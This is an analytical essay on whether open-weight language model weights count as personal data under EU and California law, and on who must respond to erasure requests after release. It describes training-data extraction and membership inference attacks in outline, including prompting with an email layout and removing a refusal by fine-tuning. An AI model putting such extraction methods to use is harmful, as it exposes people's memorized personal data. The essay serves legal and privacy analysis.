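The phrase "reasonably likely" limits this. The Board's factors include cost, time, available technology and the extra information an attacker would need. A membership inference attack that requires every other record in the training set would hardly count against a model whose training data is secret. Calculating an extraction probability would count, because anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can do it in one pass.

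It is less clear how the fifth step fits with this limit. The Board probably means that a public model has to withstand more kinds of attack, and stronger ones, than a model that only a company's employees can use. It can't mean that unknown methods count in full, since it leaves open whether any given model is anonymous. Nobody can test a model against a method that hasn't been invented, so under that reading no public model could ever be shown to be anonymous.

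The developer also has to document its case. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. It is hard to see how the developer of a large open-weight model trained on ordinary web text could make that case today. VaultGemma comes closest, but even its formal guarantee offers no useful limit for someone whose details appear in four or more sequences.

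### The contrary view from Hamburg

Five months before the Board's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) reached the opposite conclusion in a discussion paper. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. In the authority's view, people can ask a company to correct or erase what its chatbot writes about them, but they have no such rights over the model, and a company that only stores a model on its server is not processing personal data.

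The authority's main argument concerns tokens, the pieces into which software splits text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. In training, the model learns that in some contexts "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort. The authority regards this as a pattern in the language rather than information about a woman called Mia Müller.

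The authority contrasts these pieces with what the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has recognized as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each refers to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The authority argues that tokens and the learned relationships between them do not. In its view, the information in the weights doesn't relate to a person, so it doesn't matter what means someone has for identifying people.

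The HmbBfDI also rejects a comparison with encryption. The right key restores an encrypted file's original contents exactly, but no key restores a model's training data. The authority says that a model generates each answer instead of looking it up. It cites Denmark's data protection authority, which compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

A second argument is that extraction attacks may not count as a means of identifying people. Under CJEU case law, a means doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI says that attacks on language models require expertise and time that the average user lacks. An attacker can check an output only against the training data, which developers rarely publish in full, and even a match may be a coincidence. One research team put the cost of an attack at $200, but the HmbBfDI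 replies that this covered only the queries, not the expertise, the labour or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. It also says that deliberately overcoming a developer's safeguards might be a crime in Germany.

### Testing both views against extraction

The token argument is flawed because it would also mean that a customer database contains no personal data. A database stores "Mia Müller" as a series of bytes, and the information that identifies her is in how the bytes are arranged, not in any single byte.

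The arrangement in a model's weights is much harder to see, but the example of "Mü" and "ller" leaves out most of it. A model predicts each token from all the text before it, not just the previous token. This is how Llama 3.1 70B could write out nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, an ability that general patterns in English can't explain.

Some of the results on personal data also support this. GPT-J failed to complete most of the phone numbers it had memorized when the text before them was in French, so it had evidently linked them to particular passages. A phone number linked to the text around it can relate to a person as much as an IP address does.

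The HmbBfDI is right that weights differ from an encrypted archive, but this doesn't help a person whose number the model memorized. The GDPR protects individuals, so the risk to her matters even if her number is the only data someone can extract.

The argument about effort is stronger, but it applies better to API models than to public weights. Someone who downloads a model has no operator's filter to overcome. A prosecutor might argue that training away a refusal counts as breaking a safeguard, but for most of the extraction methods researchers used on open-weight base models, there was no safeguard to break. An attack also doesn't always require much prior knowledge. GPT-J produced real Enron email addresses in response to prompts that contained only the layout of an email.

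The HmbBfDI's best point is that an attacker without the Enron data couldn't have told which of the addresses GPT-J produced in that experiment were real. Most of them were not in the data. The EDPB says that extracted personal data can be inaccurate, because a model infers it statistically. That may be a sufficient legal answer, but random digits next to Alice's name reveal nothing about her.

An attacker can sometimes check a model's output without the training data, for instance by calling a phone number it contains. Probabilities computed from the weights also help to confirm a long passage, but they are less useful for a phone number, which the model may have generated without having memorized it.

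Extraction therefore disproves the claim that language models never store personal data. It doesn't show that a given model has stored any particular person's data, so the Board's case-by-case approach fits the evidence better. Even the HmbBfDI advises companies that run a model locally to add filters against extraction, though it doubts that the extractable records are personal data.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position between the two. It regards the prompt as the means of identification, so the test for each application is whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter that prompt. This test works for a tool with a narrow purpose, such as one that only summarizes invoices. But public weights have no single application, and their users may include people who know Alice and know what to ask.

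### A model and the system around it

If a model isn't anonymous, its provider may still be able to build a system around it whose use falls outside the GDPR. The CNIL distinguishes the model, which is what training produces, from the system that people use, including its interface, filters and access controls. The provider must attack the system in tests and show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data through it is insignificant. The model itself remains subject to the GDPR, so the provider still has obligations under it. The CNIL recommends that the provider share enough documentation for users to check that the risk is insignificant.

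The CNIL lists measures that can reduce the risk, including limits on who can use the system, changes to its outputs, encryption of the model and access logs. It also requires that no user, even a malicious one, can reach the model directly or recover it by any means reasonably likely to be used. Licence terms can support such measures but don't replace anonymization. Publishing the weights under a licence that forbids extraction doesn't meet the requirement to prevent access to the model.

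A developer that releases its weights publicly therefore can't use this route. The answer is less clear for a hospital that installs an open-weight model in a locked system. Staff can't get the weights out of that system, but they can download the same file at home. The hospital could argue that it complies, because the CNIL describes the condition as preventing recovery of the model from interactions with the system. The argument seems weak, because the condition exists to stop people from getting around the filters, and anyone can do that with the public copy.

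The hospital has a better case for data it adds itself. If it fine-tunes the model on its clinical notes and never publishes the new weights, the notes are only in its private version. A well-built system could then protect them, though anything the base model had memorized would still be available elsewhere.

If a model is anonymous, so is a system based only on that model. But a model can lose this status without being modified, because a new extraction technique may reveal personal data that its provider had good reason to think wasn't there. If the weights are public, this would affect every copy at once.

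### Personal data for one holder and not another

A person may be identifiable only to someone who has the right information. The CJEU ruled on this in September 2025, in a case that arose from the 2017 winding-up of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular (CJEU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). The EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had to decide whether former shareholders and creditors should receive compensation. It collected their comments and passed some to a consulting firm.

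The comments were pseudonymized, meaning that codes replaced the commenters' names. Only the SRB had the information linking each comment to its author, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, held that such data is always personal data.

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held that pseudonymized data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person", because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*, the court had never stated this so explicitly before.

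The SRB still lost on its duty to inform people. The technology law society SCL reports that, according to the court, this duty doesn't depend on whether the comments were personal data for the consulting firm. The SRB knew who had written the comments, so it couldn't avoid the duty by giving them to a firm that didn't know.

The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. Applying the ruling to public weights is harder, because they aren't pseudonymized in the usual sense, where names are replaced with codes and the key is kept separately. Everyone who downloads the file gets the same weights and can read about the same attacks, but they differ in what they already know, what equipment they have, and how much effort they would make.

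Suppose Alice's number was at the bottom of a hundred archived emails. A former colleague has one of those emails with the signature cut off, and prompting the model with its text produces her number. A bakery uses the same model to write menus and has never heard of Alice. Under the ruling, a lawyer could argue that the weights are personal data for the colleague but not for the bakery.

The bakery's argument is reasonable but not certain to succeed. The test covers any means that another person is reasonably likely to use, and someone at the bakery could type the same prompt if they came across the email. If the bakery also offered the model to the public as a chatbot, the colleague might use it.

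The developer can't make this argument, because it is giving the file to everyone and can't rely on what any one recipient doesn't know. It may also still have the training data, and could then look up Alice's number and calculate how likely the model is to produce it. The ruling therefore helps some people who only use a downloaded model, but does little for whoever publishes it. A downloader who publishes a fine-tuned version is in the same position as the original developer.

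### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this idea to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would not be personal data for a controller that lacks reasonable means to identify the person concerned. The bakery would then have a much stronger case for treating the weights as outside the GDPR, even if the colleague could extract Alice's number.

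The Commission said it was taking account of the SRB ruling, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, removed the new definition from their draft the same month and agreed on their final position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that this position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymization. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the EDPB would provide technical and legal guidance so that everyone applies pseudonymization and anonymization consistently.

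An earlier draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), added a paragraph on passing pseudonymized data to a third party who can identify the people in it. A developer that publishes weights is in a comparable position, since it can't choose who receives them. But rules on pseudonymization would settle the status of weights only if a court accepted that weights are pseudonymized data, which seems doubtful.

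As of early December 2026, the old definition still applies. The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027, after which it can start negotiating the final text with the Council. The EU's national leaders had wanted the whole package settled by the end of 2026. A new definition now looks unlikely because Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting Parliament's position, also opposes it (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

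### California's answer

The Hamburg paper also drew attention outside Europe. In August 2024, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* called its finding controversial and warned of a split between American and European regulators. A month later, California adopted AB 1008, which amends the California Consumer Privacy Act, the law that gives people rights over personal information that larger companies hold about them.

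AB 1008 specifies that personal information can exist in various formats, including "abstract digital formats" such as compressed files, encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The amendment, which took effect on 1 January 2025, makes it hard to argue in California that information stops being personal once training has turned it into numbers.

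The wording also leaves open whether AB 1008 covers a file of weights on its own. The amendment refers to AI systems, and a file of weights can't output anything until someone loads it into other software. A court might regard the file as the essential part of such a system, or decide that the amendment covers only the working product. The amendment also sets no threshold for "capable of". The EDPB asks whether the chance of extraction is insignificant, but under the literal wording of AB 1008, a model that would produce Alice's number once in ten million tries is capable of producing it.

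The larger difference from EU law is that California excludes publicly available information. The exclusion covers government records and anything a company reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the general public. It also covers information shared by someone who received it from the person, if the person didn't restrict the audience.

Much of the personal data in a web crawl is therefore not personal information under this law. A programmer who put a phone number on a public GitHub page has probably made it publicly available, so the law would not cover the number even if a model had memorized it perfectly. The law would still cover an address from a hacked customer database, because nobody lawfully made it public. Under the GDPR, the phone number remains personal data wherever it appears.

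The exclusion amounts to a legal version of the argument that a model reveals nothing new when it repeats text from the web. It has the same weakness, because the definition has no express rule for a public page that its owner deleted after the developer copied it.

### What two copyright rulings add

Courts have also ruled on whether weights contain copies of creative works. In November 2025, two courts gave apparently opposite answers a week apart.

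In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich considered the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no specific training data and only reflect what they have learned from the whole dataset, a position close to the HmbBfDI's. The court held that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this memorization counted as reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics existed only as values spread across the weights. It also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for analysis, did not cover this memorization.

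*Getty Images v Stability AI*, in the High Court in London, concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy" into the UK by making the model available for download there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that a model that doesn't store or reproduce the works, and never has, is not a copy of them.

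The evidence in the two cases explains much of the difference. The Munich court had the memorized lyrics as evidence. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy because making them would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK. It did not argue that the weights contained its photographs, so the London ruling doesn't establish that weights can never contain a work. The ruling also leaves open what an English court would decide about Llama 3.1 70B and Harry Potter.

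The Munich judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it, and in December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

The Munich ruling weakens the token argument, because a court looked at the same kind of numbers and found specific texts in them. But even a final copyright ruling wouldn't decide whether weights are personal data, since copyright protects the way an author expresses something. Alice's phone number is not a creative work, so a model can memorize it without infringing copyright. A model can also disclose personal data without copying any text, for example by describing her divorce in new words.

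Conversely, a model might contain every word of a song without revealing anything about a living person apart from who wrote it. Copyright also doesn't depend on whether a person can be identified, so the Munich court didn't have to ask who might recover the lyrics, what else they would know or how much effort it would take. Under the GDPR, the answers to those questions determine whether the weights are personal data.

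## Who must act after release, and what can be done

Suppose an authority decides that an open-weight model contains Alice's phone number. The developer trained the model on web text and published it on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. A travel company downloaded it, fine-tuned it on old customer emails and now runs it as a chatbot. Tom uses a copy on his laptop to write limericks. The developer, Hugging Face, the travel company and Tom all hold the same personal data, but their obligations under the GDPR differ greatly.

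Most duties fall on the controller, which the CNIL's *AI system development* describes as whoever decides the "why" and "how" of the processing. One file can have many controllers, because each company that downloads it decides this for its own copy. The CNIL says that everyone in the chain who handles or uses a non-anonymous model has obligations, such as having a legal justification, informing people and keeping the model secure. It adds that in practice compliance depends heavily on the developer.

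### The developer and the host

The developer chose the training data and decided to publish the weights, so it is a controller for both. Private companies that scrape the web for training data often justify it by legitimate interest, according to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The company must have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Measures against memorization help show that the balance favours the company. Open publication can also count in the developer's favour, because outsiders can examine the model. But LexBlog reports that the CNIL expects safeguards in return, including restrictive licences, technical security and a way for people to exercise their rights.

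Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to become more permissive as models are adapted and shared again, sometimes contrary to the terms of the original model. If Alice's developer required users to delete outdated versions, someone who downloaded a fine-tuned copy of a fine-tuned copy might never see that clause.

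Once the travel company has its own copy, the developer no longer decides what happens to it, so the developer probably isn't a controller of the company's chatbot, though the EDPB tells authorities to consider whether companies share control. The developer is still responsible for having released the file.

Hugging Face could argue that it only stores files on its users' instructions. That would make it a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. A CJEU ruling from December 2025 makes this argument harder. A user of an advertising site run by the Romanian company Russmedia had posted a woman's photographs and phone number in a false advert for sexual services. The company removed the advert within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the company was a controller of the data in the advert and should have checked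 for sensitive data before publication. It is unclear how far the ruling extends to model hosting, because a host can read an advert but can't spot a phone number by looking through a file of weights.

### The travel company and Tom

The travel company decides what its chatbot is for and which emails to train it on, so it is a controller. If it publishes the fine-tuned weights, it also takes on a developer's responsibility for releasing them, along with any customer data they have memorized.

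Tom probably has no duties, because the GDPR doesn't apply to a private person's "purely personal or household activity", and writing limericks on a laptop seems a clear example. The exemption would end if he used the model for paid work or uploaded his own version for anyone to download. In *Lindqvist*, a 2003 case under the law that preceded the GDPR, the CJEU refused the exemption to a woman who had described her fellow parish volunteers on a public web page. The exemption protects only Tom. Under a recital of the GDPR, the law still applies to those who provide the means for such household processing, who arguably include the developer.

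If Tom found Alice's number and used it to harass her, other laws might help her. But the GDPR gives her little power over private copies of the model that are unused or used for harmless purposes, and nobody can find those copies.

Official guidance on these roles is late. The CNIL promised to publish recommendations in the second half of 2025 on the responsibilities of model designers, reusers and integrators, including the treatment of non-anonymous models and open source. In January 2026 it was still referring developers to a future sheet. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists non-anonymous models among the topics the CNIL planned to clarify that year. The guidance does not seem to have appeared by early December.

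### When the training was unlawful

A developer may have had no valid legal basis for using Alice's data. The EDPB considers three scenarios, which differ in who uses the model afterwards and whether it still contains personal data.

In one scenario, the developer keeps using the model. An authority can fine the developer, restrict the processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. The authority may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the earlier violation counts against it when the authority weighs the developer's interests against Alice's.

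In another, a different company uses the model, as the travel company does here. Authorities should examine each company's processing separately, so a violation by the developer doesn't automatically make the chatbot unlawful. But the travel company must still make an appropriate check that the developer didn't build the model unlawfully. It should ask where the data came from, including whether any came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found a violation. The greater the risk to people in the data, the more thorough the check should be.

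For a downloaded model, this check may not reveal much. Developers' public summaries of their training data are often vague, and there is no adverse finding to discover if no authority has investigated the model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but the EDPB doesn't treat this declaration as conclusive. The check matters more after a public ruling against the developer. The ruling doesn't directly bind the travel company, but the company can no longer plausibly say it didn't know.

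The travel company also has to weigh its own interests against Alice's. The EDPB says this weighing should take account of technical protections such as filters "which the subsequent controller cannot circumvent or influence". An API provider can offer its customers such a filter, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. The travel company can still install its own filter and argue that this protects Alice from the chatbot's users.

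In the remaining scenario, the developer trains the model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous. If the developer can demonstrate that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier violation shouldn't affect those who use it. An authority can still penalize the training, and anyone who kept an earlier public version would have a model that isn't anonymous.

### Alice asks for erasure

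Alice can ask the developer to erase her number if, for example, the developer processed it unlawfully or no longer needs it. She can make the same request to the travel company. But first someone has to establish that the number is in the model. According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), a developer may be able to show that it cannot identify her in the weights, but should let her provide more information where possible. She might supply prompts that she thinks reveal her data. The CNIL also recommends that developers keep a set of prompts for investigating such requests. Developers who still have the training data can search it for her data first, then test whether the model memorized what they find.

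They don't have to keep the training data just for this purpose, but deleting it can make a later erasure request hard to assess. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, imagine a company whose model passes a membership inference test before release. Someone whose data was used in training later asks for erasure, but the company has deleted the training data. The earlier test measured many records together, so its result is little evidence about this one person, and the company can no longer run the comparison that would settle the matter.

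Because the weights are public, Alice or an expert helping her can calculate, without the developer's cooperation, how likely the model is to produce her number. Running the model offline also ensures that the number didn't come from a web search. The number could still be a lucky guess, so the test needs controls.

If the developer can't tell whether the model has memorized a person's data, the CNIL recommends telling that person that this is possible. If the developer does find the data, it has to decide what to do, and the CNIL lets it consider the cost of retraining, the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models (2025)* notes that the energy alone for training a large model can cost several million dollars.

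In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to remove them from a model that was trained on many public sources and gives users correct information about the roles of certain public figures. The developer can in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In the other example, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim, and the company must in principle offer a solution. Alice's case falls somewhere between these two, but it would be considerably stronger if she received threatening phone calls.

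A developer normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. It can collect requests and deal with them together at the next retraining, using filters in the meantime. The CNIL accepts filters as an alternative to retraining only if they are effective and nobody can get around them. For downloaded weights, each company that runs the model would have to install the filters, and Tom has no obligation to do so.

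The CNIL prefers general filters that detect personal data over a blacklist of people who have asked for removal. A blacklist can reveal who asked, because the model's outputs about those people change. The problem would be worse if the developer distributed the blacklist with an open-weight model, since anyone could read the names.

### Alice objects

A person can ask a controller to erase data it already holds, or object to the controller using it. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, Alice can object for reasons that relate to her own situation. The developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The CNIL closely links the two rights for models because a successful objection is often the basis for erasure.

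An objection works much better before training. The EDPB suggests that developers wait a reasonable period between collecting data and using it, so that people have time to act, and that they offer an opt-out that requires no reasons. For web scraping, it suggests a list of people who don't want developers to collect their data from certain sites. To object in time, Alice would have to know that a developer was about to scrape the page with her number, and few people know this. If she objects after the weights are public, the developer can leave her data out of its next model, but others can keep using the current one.

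The CNIL warns developers that they may later have to grant requests they can refuse today, if unlearning or identification methods improve. For example, if removing one phone number from a model became cheap, developers would find it much harder to justify a refusal on grounds of cost.

### Corrections, notices and withdrawal

The developer's best option is to remove Alice's number from the training data and publish a corrected model. The CNIL recommends urging people with earlier versions to delete or replace them and, if necessary, requiring users by contract to keep their version up to date. The developer should also take down the old file, because anyone looking for deleted data can compare the two versions if both remain available.

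The GDPR requires a controller that erases data to notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB says this may include notifying companies that deploy the model. Gpt-oss-120b is downloaded three million times a month, so its developer can hardly notify everyone who has it. But the CNIL recommends keeping a record of who downloads a dataset, and developers could do the same for weights. Hugging Face lets them require users to log in and share their contact details before downloading. The developer could then reach the travel company, but not anyone who got the weights from a friend or another site.

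The company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022 and removed it in August 2024. In December 2023, Stanford researchers had reported that LAION-5B, the collection of web images that was the source of the model's training data, included links to child sexual abuse material. Runway gave no public explanation for the removal, so the dataset may not have been the reason.

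Another account soon offered the same weights on the same site, with a notice that it was a mirror unconnected to Runway. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until someone changed the address. The documentation for Hugging Face's own image-generation software now points to the mirror. The withdrawal therefore didn't make the model hard to get. A host could remove mirrors too, if it had a legal reason and could recognize them. Exact copies are easy to recognize because their files are identical, but modified versions are harder.

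### Tracing a model's relatives

The CNIL built Genmod to help find these modified versions. It first released the tool in November 2025 and now updates the data weekly from public information on Hugging Face. A user chooses a model and gets a list of its ancestors (the models it came from) and its descendants. A search with no limit on the number of generations takes about twenty seconds.

CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d'IA en source ouverte* describes four ways of making a new model from existing ones: fine-tuning, quantization, adding an adapter, and merging. Merging combines several models, for example by averaging the weights of their twelfth layers. In each case, the new model may inherit text memorized by any model it was made from.

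A released model can have many descendants. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantized versions and the other five were fine-tuned. If the original model had memorized Alice's number, the quantized versions would be the obvious ones to test first, since they contain nearly the same weights.

Tracing a model's ancestors may be just as useful to Alice. Suppose the travel company publishes its fine-tuned model and she finds her number in it. If the base model also produces the number, its developer can correct the source. If it doesn't, the number may have come from the company's customer emails, and she should write to the company instead.

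Genmod covers models and datasets on Hugging Face (Berkouk and Charles, 2025, *Open source AI project*), so it leaves out Tom's laptop, the travel company's private version and files on other sites. Even on Hugging Face, the links between models depend on what uploaders disclose. Laufer and colleagues identified a model's parents from tags in its description, and found that a third of models had no model card, the usual form of documentation. A fine-tuned version without a tag can look unrelated to its parent. Comparing the weights might reveal the connection, because fine-tuning often changes them only slightly, but this takes far more work than reading a tag.

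A link in the family tree also doesn't prove that a descendant memorized the same data. Later training or merging may have weakened the memory of Alice's number, so someone still has to test each model.

### When a new attack appears

A model that was anonymous at release can stop being anonymous when extraction techniques improve. Brännvall and colleagues explain that the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymization apply the same rule to data in general.

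If a new attack extracts personal data, the CNIL expects the developer to prevent people from exploiting the weakness and, where possible, to consider whether anyone already has and, if so, who. The developer must then decide whether the extraction is a personal data breach. If it is, the developer must document what data the attack exposed and how. It must also notify the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk, and inform those people if the risk is high. Under the GDPR, the 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach.

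Once the weights are public, the developer can't block the attack or search logs for earlier attempts. It can withdraw the file and warn users, but it may never find out whether an attacker got Alice's number. It also may not know whom to inform, since the attack could expose people whose data the developer can't identify. The GDPR allows a public announcement instead of individual messages when contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort.

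Whether this is a breach is debatable. The GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security that leads to outcomes such as unauthorized disclosure, and the developer published the weights deliberately. But it didn't intend to disclose Alice's number, and the weights were safe to publish only if they were anonymous. The CNIL leaves the developer to assess this case by case, and a cautious developer would notify.

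The CNIL says that a developer may escape liability for a breach if it carried out and documented a sufficient analysis, an unforeseeable advance then made extraction possible, and it responded properly. How much this protects publishers of open weights depends on what "unforeseeable" means. Developers can foresee that attacks will improve over the years that people keep the weights, even though nobody can predict a particular attack. A developer whose model only just passed the tests available at release would therefore have a weak excuse. For serious incidents, the CNIL may require the developer to retrain or remove the model.

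### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did so in three well-known cases:

- Everalbum ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that it misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures.
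- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app for children had collected without proper parental consent.
- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. A 2023 settlement required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

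Such an order takes away what a company gained by breaking the rules, which a fine may not do. It can also protect the people whose information is in the data if the company controls every copy of the model. None of the three companies had put its models online for anyone to download.

If the FTC issued the same order for an open-weight model, the developer would have to delete its copies and stop offering the file, and would lose whatever it earned from running the model. The order would also warn other developers. But people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them after the developer had lost the model. A duty to tell third parties, like the one in the Rite Aid settlement, would help with known business users. To go further, the FTC would have to act against other companies that use the model, which would require finding them and showing that they had broken the law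 themselves.

European authorities formally have similar powers, but their best-known actions against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, concerned its hosted service. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, after DeepSeek told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June 2025 Berlin's authority reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent users' data to China. Neither action removed the weights of DeepSeek-R1 from Hugging Face. Removing them wouldn't have addressed Berlin's complaint, because someone who runs the weights on their own computer doesn't send prompts to China. An authority concerned about memorized data could try reporting the weights to Hugging Face as illegal content, but it would first need evidence of what they contain.

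### Acting before the weights exist

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) does much of its work on AI before companies launch their products. It supervises many large technology companies on behalf of the EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. From 2021 to 2025 it dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services. *Data Protection Commission's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation (2026)* describes a voluntary process in which the regulator can influence a product's design before any processing starts. Most cases ended in recommendations. The regulator's main concerns included the legal basis for training, clear information for the public, the protection of children, and data minimization (using no more personal data than necessary).

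Data minimization matters most for open weights because it reduces what the model can memorize. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. They committed not to do so after the regulator intervened. That commitment also protects people who wrote to a user of such an agent without knowing the agent could read their messages.

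The regulator says it will check that the companies keep these commitments and will take further action if necessary. It has less influence over a developer that has no European office and publishes its weights without offering a service in Europe, although it has supervised DeepSeek.
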